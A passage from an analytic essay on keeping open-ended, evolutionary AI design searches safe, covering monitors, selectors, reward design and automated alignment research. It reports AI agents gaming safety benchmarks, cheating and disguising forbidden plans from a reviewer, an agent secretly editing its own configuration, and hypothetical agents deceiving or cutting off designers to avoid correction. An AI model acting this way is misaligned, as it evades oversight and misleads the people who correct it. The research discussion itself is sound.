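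One of the scaffolds split each question into parts, usually dropping the answer options, and lowered average measured safety by 7.3 points. An algorithm that designs agents can rewrite questions in the same way, and it would keep a rewrite that raised the score whether or not the agent had become safer.

Averages also hid large differences between models. On the sycophancy questions, the same scaffold made Claude Opus 4.6 score 16.8 points lower and Llama 4 score 18.8 points higher. A developer who evolved a safe scaffold around one model would therefore need to retest it after switching models. The choice of benchmark explained 15.1% of the variation in results and the choice of scaffold only 0.5%, but nobody had selected these scaffolds for safety. A search that keeps the most extreme scaffolds can find much larger effects, as AgentBreeder did.

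### People as selectors

People can also choose which candidates become parents, a method called *interactive evolution*. Sheth and colleagues cite Picbreeder, a website where visitors evolved pictures together, as an example of people steering an open-ended search. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest that people could also change the incentives during a run, stop an agent that is about to cause harm, or breed the finished agents further. A 2014 experiment combined interactive evolution with a search for novelty and found that human input made the search more efficient. Ecoffet and colleagues propose testing whether human input also makes the resulting agents safer.

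This approach helps because people can often recognise bad behaviour they would not have thought to forbid. Someone who saw the robot vacuum puncture its own bag would reject that behaviour immediately. But someone watching the maze agents would have no reason to prefer the exit-seeker to the green-seeker, since both go to the exit as long as every exit is green.

The main obstacle is the time people would spend judging responses. A run of AgentBreeder produces 200 scaffolds, each of which answers 100 harmful requests. If a person took 30 seconds to judge each response, one run would need about 167 hours of work. People could instead judge 1,000 of the 20,000 responses, which would take a little over eight hours, and a reward model trained on those judgements could rate the rest. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest using such models, which already work in ordinary reinforcement learning, as selectors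 in open-ended evolution. But the search is meant to produce candidates unlike the ones people have rated, and the model's predictions are least reliable for those, so people would have to keep supplying new ratings, as with the judge in OMNI.

Human judgement can also define what counts as *different*. In *Diversity from Human Feedback*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2023) ask people to compare behaviours and learn from the answers which differences matter to them. They then use this learned measure of difference in MAP-Elites, an algorithm that divides the search space into niches and keeps the best candidate found in each. On a set of standard simulated tasks, the solutions were more varied by human standards than those from methods that learned without human feedback. *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback* (2023) takes a similar approach. Both methods aim for variety, not safety, and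 a search for variety favours finding a dangerous behaviour if people see it as clearly different from the others.

### Reaching good designs without testing dangerous ones

A selector acts only after the process has tested a candidate, which is too late if the test can cause harm. For example, testing a robot controller might break the robot. Ecoffet and colleagues therefore call for research on *selective discovery*, finding the wanted parts of a search space without ever evaluating a catastrophic candidate.

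They propose a benchmark based on an experiment in which MAP-Elites evolved images. Each niche was a category known to an image-recognition network, and an image's score in a niche was the network's confidence that it belonged there. In the benchmark, a steering algorithm receives a list W of wanted categories and a list F of forbidden ones, and decides which images to breed from. If s_c(x) is the score of image x in category c, and τ is a high threshold, the algorithm succeeds if

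- for every c in W, at least one image in the run has s_c(x) ≥ τ, and
- for every c in F, every image in the run has s_c(x) < τ.

Suppose a search should produce a "banjo" but must never produce a "rifle". Both are long and thin, so breeding from any long, thin shape is risky. An algorithm that knew what the category names meant might breed from guitars instead. In a simpler version, a search has to find as many new ways of moving as it can without ever testing one that crashes into a wall. Ecoffet and colleagues proposed these benchmarks but did not run them.

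The requirement never to test a dangerous candidate is very hard to meet in a long search. Sheth and colleagues mention a program-writing search that needed about a million iterations to find a useful result. If one candidate in a million were catastrophic, and the candidates were independent, a search of that length would have a 63% chance of testing at least one. To cut that chance to 1%, the steering algorithm would have to reduce the rate of catastrophic candidates to about one in 100 million.

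Sheth and colleagues suggest borrowing methods from safe exploration, the part of reinforcement learning that tries to prevent accidents during training. One of these methods uses a statistical model that predicts how safe a candidate x is, μ(x), and how uncertain that prediction is, σ(x). The process tests the candidate only if

μ(x) − βσ(x) ≥ h,

where h is the minimum acceptable safety and β sets the degree of caution. Let h be 0.75 and β be 2. A candidate with a predicted safety of 0.90 and an uncertainty of 0.05 passes, because 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80. Another with a predicted safety of 0.95 and an uncertainty of 0.20 fails, because 0.95 − 0.40 = 0.55, even though the model expects it to be safer.

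Uncertainty is usually highest for candidates that differ most from earlier ones, so the rule tends to reject the novel candidates an open-ended search is meant to find. It can also block useful detours like those of POET's walkers. If walkers could learn a better gait only on a forbidden course, the search might never find that gait.

Selective discovery matters less when the tests are harmless. Hu and colleagues ran their generated code in isolated containers, so a bad candidate could do damage only if it escaped. Isolation helps less if the result itself is dangerous. For example, a search for scientific discoveries might find a way to make a dangerous biological agent.

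### Learning which incentives to set

All these methods rely on people to guess which incentives will lead to good agents. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest training a controller to choose the incentives. It would receive an exact statement of the ideal objective and output explicit incentives that lead the search to agents that satisfy that objective. This is a two-level optimization. Let U be a function that scores any agent by the ideal objective, and let φ stand for the explicit incentives.

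- Inner level: the generating process runs with incentives φ and produces an agent a(φ).
- Outer level: the controller looks for φ\* = argmax over φ of E[ U(a(φ)) ].

The expectation is needed because two runs with the same incentives may produce different agents. A controller trained on many objectives could learn to find suitable incentives for a new U without starting again.

Suppose the vacuum-cleaner company tries three incentives. When it rewards the dirt collected, the winning design punctures its bag and scores 20 out of 100 on U. When it rewards clean floors, the winner cleans well but knocks over vases and scores 70. When it rewards clean floors and penalises noise, the winner moves gently, leaves the vases standing and scores 85. The controller would choose the third, even though nobody at the company cares about noise. Rewarding U directly might work too, but in a harder search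 it could fail because every early candidate would score zero, as in Clune's example of bacteria and IQ tests.

The outer level evaluates the agents that the search produces, so it can correct for errors in translating the ideal objective into explicit incentives and the explicit incentives into agent incentives. For example, if U included tests in houses with gravel paths, explicit incentives that led to a rattle-seeking vacuum would score badly.

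But the company needs U to calculate the scores of 20, 70 and 85, because U appears in the outer formula. Someone must already have written a function that covers clean floors, intact vases and everything else the company cares about. If they forgot the cat, the controller wouldn't be penalized for incentives that produce vacuums that hit it. Learned incentives therefore depend on value specification already being solved, as Ecoffet and colleagues acknowledge. They still want the experiment done because it could show how far anyone can steer an open-ended search towards a known target, which researchers can choose themselves in a simulated world.

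It would also be expensive, because the controller has to run a complete search to evaluate each set of incentives. At AgentBreeder's cost of about $200 a run, trying 1,000 sets once each would cost $200,000, and searches with unpredictable results would need several runs per set. Smaller versions of the idea are affordable. *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI* describes a method that evolves loss functions, the formulas a network is trained to minimise. The evolved formulas made networks more robust to inputs that attackers had altered. However, this kind of robustness is easy to measure, unlike most human values.

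### Limits on each step

Sheth and colleagues also propose restricting the search without specifying its goal. A novelty budget would limit how much each new artifact may differ from the previous one, and a complexity budget would limit how much more complex it may be. Reviewers would then always be looking at something fairly close to what they already understood.

Such a budget slows the search but doesn't limit how far it can eventually go. If each agent may be at most 5% more complex than its parent, an agent 100 generations later can still be about 130 times as complex as the first. The budget is useful only if people review the agents along the way and can stop the search. For example, *Qualixar OS* (2026), a system for running groups of agents, caps the reward for improvement at 0.15 per iteration and sends the work to a person after five iterations, or earlier if it has used three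 times its budget. Its designers say they deliberately gave up unlimited improvement, but the design alone is not evidence that it keeps agents safe.

A budget also needs a measure of difference that reflects behaviour. Yu and colleagues found almost no correlation between how much two evolved scaffolds differed in code and how much they differed in score. Small edits can have large effects. Sheth and colleagues cite a report of an OpenClaw agent that scheduled a nightly task to add instructions to its own configuration file, and whose user noticed the change in its behaviour only two weeks later. A limit on the number of changed lines would probably have allowed each of those additions.

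Written principles are another kind of limit. They can stay the same while the search moves into new areas, and a language model can judge whether a candidate follows them, as in AgentBreeder. Sheth and colleagues concede that principles can't cover every unsafe behaviour. A principle such as "do not deceive users" also needs interpretation in situations its writers never imagined, and a search that produces new designs will keep creating them.

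Where designers can state a requirement formally, they can exclude violations before the search starts. *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI* gives two examples. MermaidFlow produces only well-formed workflows that can run, and SEVerA admits a generated program only after verifying that it has specified properties. These safeguards are useful, but they cover properties much simpler than human values. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026) generalises the idea by requiring every update to a robot to stay within an admissible region. It also finds that existing systems don't explicitly prevent updates from removing abilities the robot needs to be safe.

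### Oversight that evolves with the search

An overseer trained at the start of a search may not detect dangers in what the search produces later. Sheth and colleagues therefore suggest overseers that evolve alongside the main system and specialise in judging its safety. Monitors that use little compute could screen everything and pass suspicious cases to more capable models or to people.

Suppose a process produces 10,000 artifacts a day, of which 10 are dangerous, and a monitor flags 90% of the dangerous ones and 2% of the rest. People have to examine about 209 artifacts a day instead of 10,000, and the monitor misses one dangerous artifact. It would miss more if it never changed while the artifacts became less familiar, which is the reason to let it evolve.

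Related methods already exist in computer security and model testing. Rainbow Teaming evolves a varied set of prompts that make a model misbehave. Training the model on these prompts improved its resistance to attacks it wasn't trained on. Other systems evolve attacks and defences in response to each other.

Choosing what to reward an evolving overseer for is harder than choosing rewards for attackers and defenders, which can be scored by whether an attack succeeds. No comparable test shows whether a new kind of artifact is good for people. Rewarding the overseer for agreeing with past human judgements may teach it little about new artifacts. Rewarding it for agreeing with other AI judges could let the whole group drift away from what people want without any member detecting it. An evolving overseer is also a generated system, so its explicit incentives need the same care as those of any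 other generated system.

Wu and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping their evaluator fixed. *Evolution Under Fire* offers a partial compromise, in which the tests adapt to the agent but the agent can't change the rules for scoring them. This works well if people can recognise a failure and only need help finding it, but less well for artifacts so new that people don't know how to judge them.

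### Do speed, novelty and safety conflict?

Sheth and colleagues argue that steering always involves a trade-off between speed, novelty and safety, and that improving any two necessarily makes the third worse. In this "impossible triangle", speed is the rate at which a system generates artifacts, novelty is how original they are, and safety means keeping to constraints and avoiding harm. They claim that the trade-off follows from the nature of open-ended search.

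They don't derive the claim from their definition of open-endedness, and they support it with one example. Within 60 days of its launch, OpenClaw reportedly had over 300,000 users and a registry of more than 5,400 add-on skills, in which a security audit found 512 vulnerabilities. The example shows that a fast-growing system can have many security problems, but without a slower or less original registry for comparison, it doesn't show that speed or novelty caused them.

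A simple model makes it easier to see when the claim would hold. Suppose a process releases s artifacts a day, a fraction p of them would cause harm, and reviewers can check C artifacts a day and catch a fraction c of the harmful ones they check. If s is at least as large as C, the number of harmful artifacts that get through each day is

H = p(s − cC).

Let p be 1%, C be 100 and c be 90%. At 100 artifacts a day, H is 0.1, or one harmful artifact every ten days. At 1,000 a day, H is 9.1, because most artifacts go unchecked. If the process stays at 100 a day but reviewers catch only half of the harmful artifacts because they are unfamiliar, H rises to 0.5. So both speed and novelty reduce safety when the reviewers stay the same.

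But the reviewers could improve too. If they check all 1,000 artifacts and catch 99% of the harmful ones, H goes back to 0.1, even though the process is ten times as fast and its artifacts are just as novel. Improving two of the three properties therefore doesn't necessarily make the third worse. In this model, the conflict comes from limited review, so better oversight reduces it.

The experiments on safety scores are also some evidence against a strict trade-off. Yu and colleagues found that better scaffolds often improved both the functionality and the security of code, and AgentBreeder's MMLU scaffold became much safer with no measurable loss of capability. But the DROP run shows that a real trade-off can appear even when the search selects for both safety and capability. These studies measured capability but not speed or novelty, so they don't test the triangle directly.

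A weaker version of the claim is surely true. If every artifact carries some risk, the safest process produces nothing, so no process can be both as fast and as safe as possible. The same is true of making cars and medicines. A more interesting version follows from the definition of open-endedness, which requires that observers can learn from what the system produces. Learning takes time, so a system that generates new kinds of artifact faster than its overseers can learn about them will become harder to keep safe. People therefore have a reason to match the pace of a search to the pace of its oversight, which may be much slower for new medicines than for computer games.

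*The Devil Behind Moltbook* (2026) offers a more formal argument for a different three-way conflict. It models a group of AI agents that learn only from data they generate themselves, with no outside information about what is safe. According to the survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), the model's assumptions imply that continuous self-evolution, complete isolation and unchanging safety can't all hold at once. The survey treats this as a constraint on design, not a law about every system. Isolation is the obvious property for designers to give up. They can keep supplying human judgements from outside, which slows the search only by the time it takes to collect them.

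## The case for leaving values unspecified

Reward design, novelty budgets and evolving overseers all assume that people should decide what a generated agent values, even if only indirectly. Some researchers doubt this. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest that an agent may turn out better if it outgrows the incentives that produced it, citing humanity as an example.

### What people gained by departing from evolution

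Ecoffet and colleagues treat biological evolution as if someone had run it to produce a beneficial general intelligence. Its explicit incentive, to survive and reproduce, doesn't include that goal. People evolved desires that once led to reproduction, but they can now satisfy those desires without reproducing, for example by using birth control. Reason also began as an aid to survival, but people now use it to ask where their desires came from and whether to follow them. A society that existed only to maximise reproduction would treat art, justice and most intellectual work as waste. On this view, nearly everything of moral worth comes from humanity's departure from what evolution selected for.

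If that is right, making an agent's incentives match the explicit ones could be a mistake in open-ended search, where the explicit incentives are only a guess about what will lead somewhere good. Ecoffet and colleagues compare two societies that want to invent a particular technology. In one, scientists study whatever they like and share everything. In the other, a central agency assigns their topics and restricts what they tell each other. The agency would probably stifle discovery, but the free society might publish the design of a new weapon. Ecoffet and colleagues don't claim to know the right balance between freedom and control.

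A weakness of this argument is that humans are judging the human case. An agent that has departed from its incentives will tend to approve of the result, because it judges by the values it ended up with. The green-seeker from the maze example could regard its love of green as a great improvement on finding exits. Evolution also had no intentions, whereas the people who run a generating process do. They need the agent to depart *towards* their ideal objective, and the human case gives little reason to expect that it will.

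Some departures are also plainly bad. In rich countries, more people die from obesity or drug addiction than from starvation, because old desires lead to harm in new surroundings. The departures that Ecoffet and colleagues value require an agent that can examine and revise its desires.

In a discussion of the post *Four visions of transformative AI success*, its author imagines an AI that would talk its religious fundamentalist supervisor out of his faith, even though he had no interest in questioning it. The author doubts that training on human approval could produce such an AI, and thinks it would need to reflect for itself, much as people do. But the supervisor would then have no control over the conclusions the AI reached, which is a serious problem if the AI is wrong.

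### Would reflection lead to the same values?

The hope is stronger if *moral realism* is true, meaning that there are moral facts that reasoning could find. Ecoffet and colleagues say that a search might then be more likely to produce agents that reason their way to the same moral judgements as people. Without such facts, reflection could still make an agent's values more consistent, but agents with different starting desires would have no particular reason to converge. For example, a green-seeker might reflect for years and conclude that it should care only about the purest greens.

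The *orthogonality thesis* counts against this hope. It holds that any level of intelligence can serve almost any goal. If that is true, intelligence alone doesn't guarantee anything about an agent's values, and a superintelligent agent could understand that making paperclips is trivial and still turn the planet into paperclips. Ecoffet and colleagues consider the thesis fairly well supported, although people seem able to escape their inborn desires to some extent. But the thesis only describes which agents are possible, not which ones a given search will tend to produce. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* questions the common assumption that AIs would have alien or random preferences unless people made extraordinary efforts to align them.

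*AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) argues that a superintelligence would be bound to act on moral truth only if the right versions of three contested views were all true: moral realism, cognitivism (moral judgements are beliefs that can be true or false) and internalism (making a moral judgement brings some motivation to act on it). *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) adds that the moral truth would have to be good for humans when AIs applied it. For example, an AI that obeyed rules against lying and killing might still not care whether people flourished.

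The hope therefore depends on four claims:

1. Moral facts exist.
2. The agent can discover them.
3. Discovering them changes what it does.
4. What they require is good for people.

If each of the four claims has a 70% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true is only 24%. Even at 90% each, it is 66%.

An essay from the research organisation Forethought gives reasons to worry less about the fourth claim. It argues that human values will change greatly over long periods anyway, and that a future without such AIs is likely to be far from ideal. It also suggests a deal in which present values govern nearby space while AIs use distant regions to produce as much value as possible. This reply helps only if the other three claims are true.

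Building an AI that assumes moral realism also carries a risk. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) describes a hypothetical AI that takes the Golden Rule for a moral fact in a world that has none. Suppose Bob loves surprise visits and Alice hates them. The AI might treat Alice's dislike as a mistake to correct, since Bob is treating her as he would like to be treated. Alice would be better off with an AI that asked her what she wanted.

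Agents might also come to share human morality because they evolved under similar conditions. In *Against Coercion*, Sekatskaya (2026) considers both routes possible and calls them "natural alignment". But she argues that they fail if people control AIs by force, because autonomous agents won't keep norms that others use to suppress them. This prediction assumes that the agents care about their own autonomy, and a search may not produce agents that do.

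### When a search keeps cooperative agents

The evolutionary route doesn't require any moral facts. Ecoffet and colleagues would like to know how human morality evolved, how inevitable it was, and which selection pressures make it more likely. They point to work on *artificial morality*, which explores how moral behaviour can emerge among simulated agents, and expect it to give hints about what makes agents cooperative.

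A standard model in game theory, the repeated prisoner's dilemma, makes some of the conditions precise. In each round, two agents choose whether to cooperate or defect. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. After every round, there is a probability w that the same two agents play again. A reciprocator cooperates first and then copies its partner's last move. Two reciprocators earn 3/(1 − w) each on average, while an agent that always defects earns 5 from a reciprocator once and 1 per round after that. The reciprocators do at least as well if

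3/(1 − w) ≥ 5 + w/(1 − w), which means w ≥ 1/2.

With w at 0.9, a reciprocator earns 30 from another reciprocator, and a defector that meets one earns only 14. A population of reciprocators is therefore safe from defectors, but it may never form. A lone reciprocator among defectors earns 9, while the defectors earn 10 from each other, so a search would discard it. Reciprocators can spread only if at least about 5% of their partners are reciprocators.

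Cooperation thus depends on whether agents meet again, remember each other and find partners like themselves. A designer can set all of these conditions, so a competitive world doesn't have to produce the vices Clune feared. But agents do well by reciprocating because their partners can punish them if they don't, and people may be unable to punish a much more capable agent. Agents could also cooperate with each other at people's expense.

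In response to the hope for emergent cooperation, Sheth and colleagues argue that coordination is not evidence of reliable self-regulation or safety. They argue that coordination seen in controlled settings may not last in long-running, weakly constrained systems, and that groups can amplify failures. They give no experiment to support this, but the model illustrates how they could be right. If w falls from 0.9 to 0.1, a reciprocator earns 3.3 against another reciprocator, while a defector earns 5.1 against a reciprocator. Further selection would then favour defectors, even though every test in the original world had shown cooperation.

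### A search that writes the objectives

Researchers have already built a search in which no human writes the agents' objectives. *Habitats* (Bolouri, Mehenni and Toyama, 2026) evolves a population of reward functions, each paired with an agent trained to maximise it. It scores every agent on every reward and keeps a pair only if its agent beats all the others on its own reward and also beats random behaviour. One language model then decides what kind of reward to try next, and another writes the code for it.

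In a card-handling world with no set task, the search moved from rewarding cards in ascending order to rewarding patterns of prime numbers and divisibility. A simulated runner learned to gallop backwards. The final agents were about 1.8 times as diverse as those from a version without the planning model, although diversity was measured against each method's own rewards.

The survival rule tests whether an objective is learnable and whether its own agent pursues it best, but not whether the objective is worth pursuing. A reward for breaking vases would survive if an agent could learn to break them better than its rivals. In *Habitats*, Bolouri and colleagues leave values open during the search, but they warn that such a system could produce unintended goals outside controlled simulations and call for human approval before deployment.

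### An agent that avoids learning its purpose

Garcia (2024), in *Agents Need Not Know Their Purpose*, proposes instead that designers give the agent a goal but hide it, and make the agent want to avoid finding out what it is. Garcia argues that a sufficiently intelligent agent of this kind would act in ways its designers approve of, whatever the hidden goal was.

The design has three constraints. The agent can ask a sealed component to score a possible situation, but it can't inspect or change that component. Once it has chosen an action, it forgets the score of the situation it chose. It also can't delete anything else from its memory. Since the Gödel machine can read and rewrite its own utility function, Garcia calls this agent "the anti-Gödel machine". Its total utility is

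u(s, K) = u′(s) − k(u′(s)),

where u′ is the hidden function, s is the situation, K is what the agent knows, and k is a penalty for what it knows about u′.

According to this argument, the agent can model its designers well enough to predict what they would disapprove of. If it does something they dislike, they will correct it by explaining what it did wrong, which gives it information about the hidden function. The agent wants to avoid getting this information, so it does what they approve of.

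Suppose the robot vacuum's hidden function is the amount of dirt it collects. Puncturing the bag scores 100, cleaning properly scores 60, and a correction subtracts 50. If the owner is certain to notice the punctured bag, puncturing scores only 100 − 50 = 50, which is less than 60, so the vacuum cleans properly.

One premise conflicts with the claim that any hidden function will work. An owner who says "stop puncturing the bag" tells the vacuum what the owner wants, and the vacuum learns about its hidden function from this only if that function reflects the owner's wishes. If the two are unrelated, the vacuum loses nothing by being corrected and has no reason to avoid it.

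Deception is a larger problem. Let p be the probability that the vacuum can hide the punctured bag. Puncturing is then worth 100 − (1 − p)k, so the penalty deters it only if

k > 40/(1 − p).

At p = 0.99, the penalty k must exceed 4,000, and at p = 0.9999 it must exceed 400,000. Garcia is right that for any p below 1, a large enough penalty exists, and he admits that the method fails at p = 1. But designers have to choose the penalty before they know how good the agent will become at deception. This undermines his claim that alignment becomes more likely as agents become more intelligent, because a more intelligent agent is probably also a better deceiver.

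A very large penalty also gives the agent a strong reason to find other ways to prevent corrections, such as cutting off contact with its designers. Garcia thinks the same calculation deters this, but that calculation has the same weakness here. He concedes that the agent's best strategy may be to change what its designers want, and leaves that problem to future work.

Nobody has tested the design. In 2024, Garcia thought that no agent could model other minds well enough for an experiment, and he didn't know whether the constraints could work in language models. Someone would also have to measure how much an agent knows about a function, which is hard for a neural network. When agents are generated by a search that can rewrite their code, the search can also remove the constraints. If it selects for the hidden score alone, it will favour agents that ignore the penalty.

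### If the search ran again

Anyone who leaves values to a search is trusting it to produce good ones reliably. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued that if evolution ran again from the start, human-level intelligence would probably not appear. Ecoffet and colleagues describe the evidence from nature as mixed. If values depend on accident as much as Gould thought intelligence did, one good run is little evidence that the next will be good.

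Ecoffet and colleagues proposed *forking* one run into copies with different random seeds, which would show how much still depended on chance at the moment of the fork. To apply this to values, researchers would need to test what the agents in each copy pursue in situations where the possible goals lead to different behaviour. They would also need many copies. If 20 forks all produced friendly agents, the true rate of unfriendly outcomes could still be as high as 14% at the 95% confidence level. If 100 forks all did, the limit would fall to about 3%.

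Researchers have run forking experiments on other outcomes. In *Identifying potentiating events in evolutionary search using replay experiments*, Ferguson and Lalejini (2026) evolved 1,000 populations of small programs to classify numbers as small, large or neither. Only three populations found a perfect solution within 200 generations. For each of those three, the researchers saved every generation up to the solution and started 100 new runs from each saved generation.

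In one population, the share of reruns that succeeded jumped from 1% at generation 38 to 40% at generation 39, while the best program's score stayed at 75%. The population didn't find the solution until generation 75. In another, the share rose from 5% to 62% in a single generation, while the best score increased from 75% to 76%. In the third, the chance of success sometimes fell substantially as the population evolved.

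If values behave similarly, a search could become likely to produce bad ones while its scores look normal. But the experiment measured problem-solving, and Ferguson and Lalejini deliberately chose a problem that their system rarely solved. Chance would matter much less for outcomes that nearly every run reaches, so the result can't show how much values depend on it. *Directing Open-Ended Evolution in Artificial Life via Multi-Scale Path Divergence* (2026) also runs independent continuations from saved states of simulated worlds, but it measures how far the worlds diverge, not what any agent values. In *Habitats*, the number of distinct learned behaviours varied substantially between three random seeds, but those were separate runs, so they can't show when the differences became fixed.

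No published experiment appears to have forked a search and compared the values of the resulting agents. Cost is one obstacle. AgentBreeder costs about $200 a run and the average fork covers half a run, so starting 100 forks from each of its 20 generations would cost roughly $200,000. An exact fork also requires recreating the system's internal states and environmental feedback, which Sheth and colleagues say may be difficult for open-ended systems.

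If the forks produced different values, people could run many searches and keep the agents with good values. But they would need a way to recognise good values, which brings back much of the problem that leaving values unspecified was meant to avoid. If the forks all produced the same values, people could predict the result of a search, but those values might be bad every time.

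## Having AI systems align their successors

People need to recognise good agents whether they steer a search or leave its values open, but a search can produce agents much faster than people can examine them. Some developers therefore want AI systems to do the alignment work as well as the design. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives one reason to build an automated AI researcher as its potential to also do research on safety and alignment. Anthropic says that once its Claude models are better at alignment research than the best people, it might want them to align their stronger successors directly.

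In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) describe how such a plan might work, although they doubt it is safe. Developers first build agents that can run alignment experiments, then check that these agents are not secretly pursuing goals of their own. The agents help align the next generation and gather evidence that it is safe. That generation does the same for the one after it, and people hand over more of the research each time. The hope is that each step is small enough for the current agents to manage. The plan doesn't require a proof that a successor is safe, so it avoids the obstacle from Löb's theorem, but the evidence has to be good enough to replace a proof.

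### How far AI development is automated

In September 2026, OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Before June, the agents had worked fewer total hours than the people.

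These figures measure activity, which may grow faster than progress. OpenAI warns that code and experiments are easy to count but hard to interpret. Its computing power also grew over the same period. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up a tiny share of what the agents wrote, and people still set the research priorities.

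Anthropic says that Claude writes 80% of its code and that human review has become the bottleneck (The Next Web, *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*). All these figures come from the companies themselves. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed an Anthropic risk report's claims about automated research and found that a survey of the company's staff provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. METR criticised the survey's sample size and wording, among other things, and objected that Anthropic had overlooked how much AI might speed up research before fully automating it.

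### An automated search for better training

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026) reports an experiment at Anthropic that tested part of the plan. Chen, Wen and Kirchner built "automated alignment researchers", agents that run on Claude Opus 4.8, and had them correct ten known faults in small open language models. For each fault, the table shows how much the best method closed the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score.

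| Fault | What the model does wrong | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a proxy for what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | Says what it privately knows to be false when pressured | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the data it processes | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with harmful requests wrapped in a trick | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% |
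| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions to gain an advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

In each run, four agents first surveyed earlier research on the fault. Five researcher agents then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read the survey and the results so far, choose a training method, and write a short paper describing the method before seeing how it performed. Monitoring models compared the paper with the code and rejected methods that broke the rules. For example, an agent could not train the small model on benchmark questions or on text from Claude, because Chen and colleagues wanted the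 improvement to come from the method rather than from imitating a better-behaved model. The small model then trained for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. A separate program scored it and posted the result for all five agents to build on.

This procedure is itself a generating process, though its candidates are training methods and not agents. Its explicit incentives are scores on three to five safety benchmarks per fault. For each benchmark b, the score is the share of the gap that the method closed:

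closed(b) = (score_b − baseline_b) / (1 − baseline_b).

If the original model scored 0.4 and the trained model scores 0.7, the method has closed half the gap. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which penalises uneven results. A method that closed 90%, 90% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks would have an ordinary average of 63% but a geometric mean of 43%. A method that brought no improvement on any one of the benchmarks would score zero, however well it did on the others.

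For each fault, Chen and colleagues also kept one benchmark hidden from the agents. The highest-scoring method for every fault beat the original model on the hidden benchmark. They then chose the leading method that did best on this benchmark and applied it to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, where the gains persisted.

Another test used Petri, an automated audit in which a language model invents a scenario, talks to the model under test and tries to bring out bad behaviour. The trained models did better than the originals for almost every fault and conversation length. This is good evidence, because nobody had selected the methods by their Petri scores. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both the auditor and the judge, so it may overlook some of the same faults as the Claude agents that devised the methods.

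The variety of benchmarks mattered, because the improvement didn't generalise when the agents optimised for only one. This fits the maze example, where adding mazes helps only if the exit-seeker and the green-seeker behave differently in them.

### What the fixes cost

Anthropic's summary says that the agents improved safety without degrading the models' capabilities, but the check described in the appendix to the full study could have missed substantial losses. Chen and colleagues measured capability with 300 questions on academic subjects, 200 mathematics problems and 200 tests of following instructions. They rejected a method only if the trained model's entire margin of error lay below the original's. With samples this small, the check would catch only drops larger than roughly 11 to 13 points.

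The models became worse at following instructions after each of the ten fixes, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. The fix for reward hacking also lowered mathematics scores by 10 points. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their check can rule out a collapse in capability but can't show that capability is unchanged. A developer would have good reason to reject many of these fixes if they lowered instruction-following by 10 points.

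A monitor also found agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent submitted the same method again, hoping to score higher by luck. Others copied the format of a benchmark or tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of the confirmed attempts became a reported result. However, the monitor was Opus 4.8, the same model the agents were built on. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of the cheating, but only because such attempts still tend to show up in the model's written reasoning, which may not be true of later models.

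### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year and had published on at least one of the ten faults. Each person had up to eight hours. The ideas covered seven of the faults, and on each, the agents' best method closed more of the gap than the best human idea. The agents overtook the people after 6.4 hours on average. Each agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for each researcher.

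Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. The people submitted their ideas without seeing a score and had no chance to revise them, while the agents tried roughly 150 methods for each fault. On three of the seven faults, no human idea that passed the capability check scored above zero. But a zero may only mean that the idea failed on one benchmark, and its author might have fixed the problem after seeing the result.

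Picking the best of many noisy scores also exaggerates how good the winner is. If 150 methods were equally good and each score had a random error of about 3 points, the highest score would be about 8 points too high. The agents' advantage also depends on which human baseline they are compared with. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average over several runs, while six human proposals averaged 20%. But Anthropic also reports that the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human proposal.

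Chen and colleagues also started 30 runs from a human idea, and these did about as well as 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. The agents relied heavily on published literature in both cases, so this doesn't show that they can do without human research. For sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods used one published technique. Yang and colleagues likewise found that machine-designed methods mostly stay close to human ones. Chen and colleagues' study supports a division of labour in which people build the tests, agents search for promising methods and people refine them.

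### A weaker model trains a stronger one

In these experiments, a strong model corrected much weaker ones, but to align a successor, a weaker model has to correct a stronger one. Chen and colleagues therefore ran an early trial in which Claude Sonnet 5 chose training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8. The unfinished model had received some initial alignment-related training, but not most of Anthropic's usual alignment training.

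The agent had to address all ten faults together. Chen and colleagues rejected any attempt that made a fault significantly worse, made the model refuse more harmless requests, or made it better at noticing that it was being tested. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions. The best one used only about 2,400 training examples and closed 65% of the safety gap as measured by Petri, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8.

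Anthropic describes this as roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production alignment procedure, but the agent's task was narrower. It had to correct ten faults and could check each attempt with the same kind of audit used to evaluate the result. Production training covers a wider range of behaviour, including political bias, which the trial didn't measure. Chen and colleagues also didn't test whether the improvement would last through extensive further training on other tasks.

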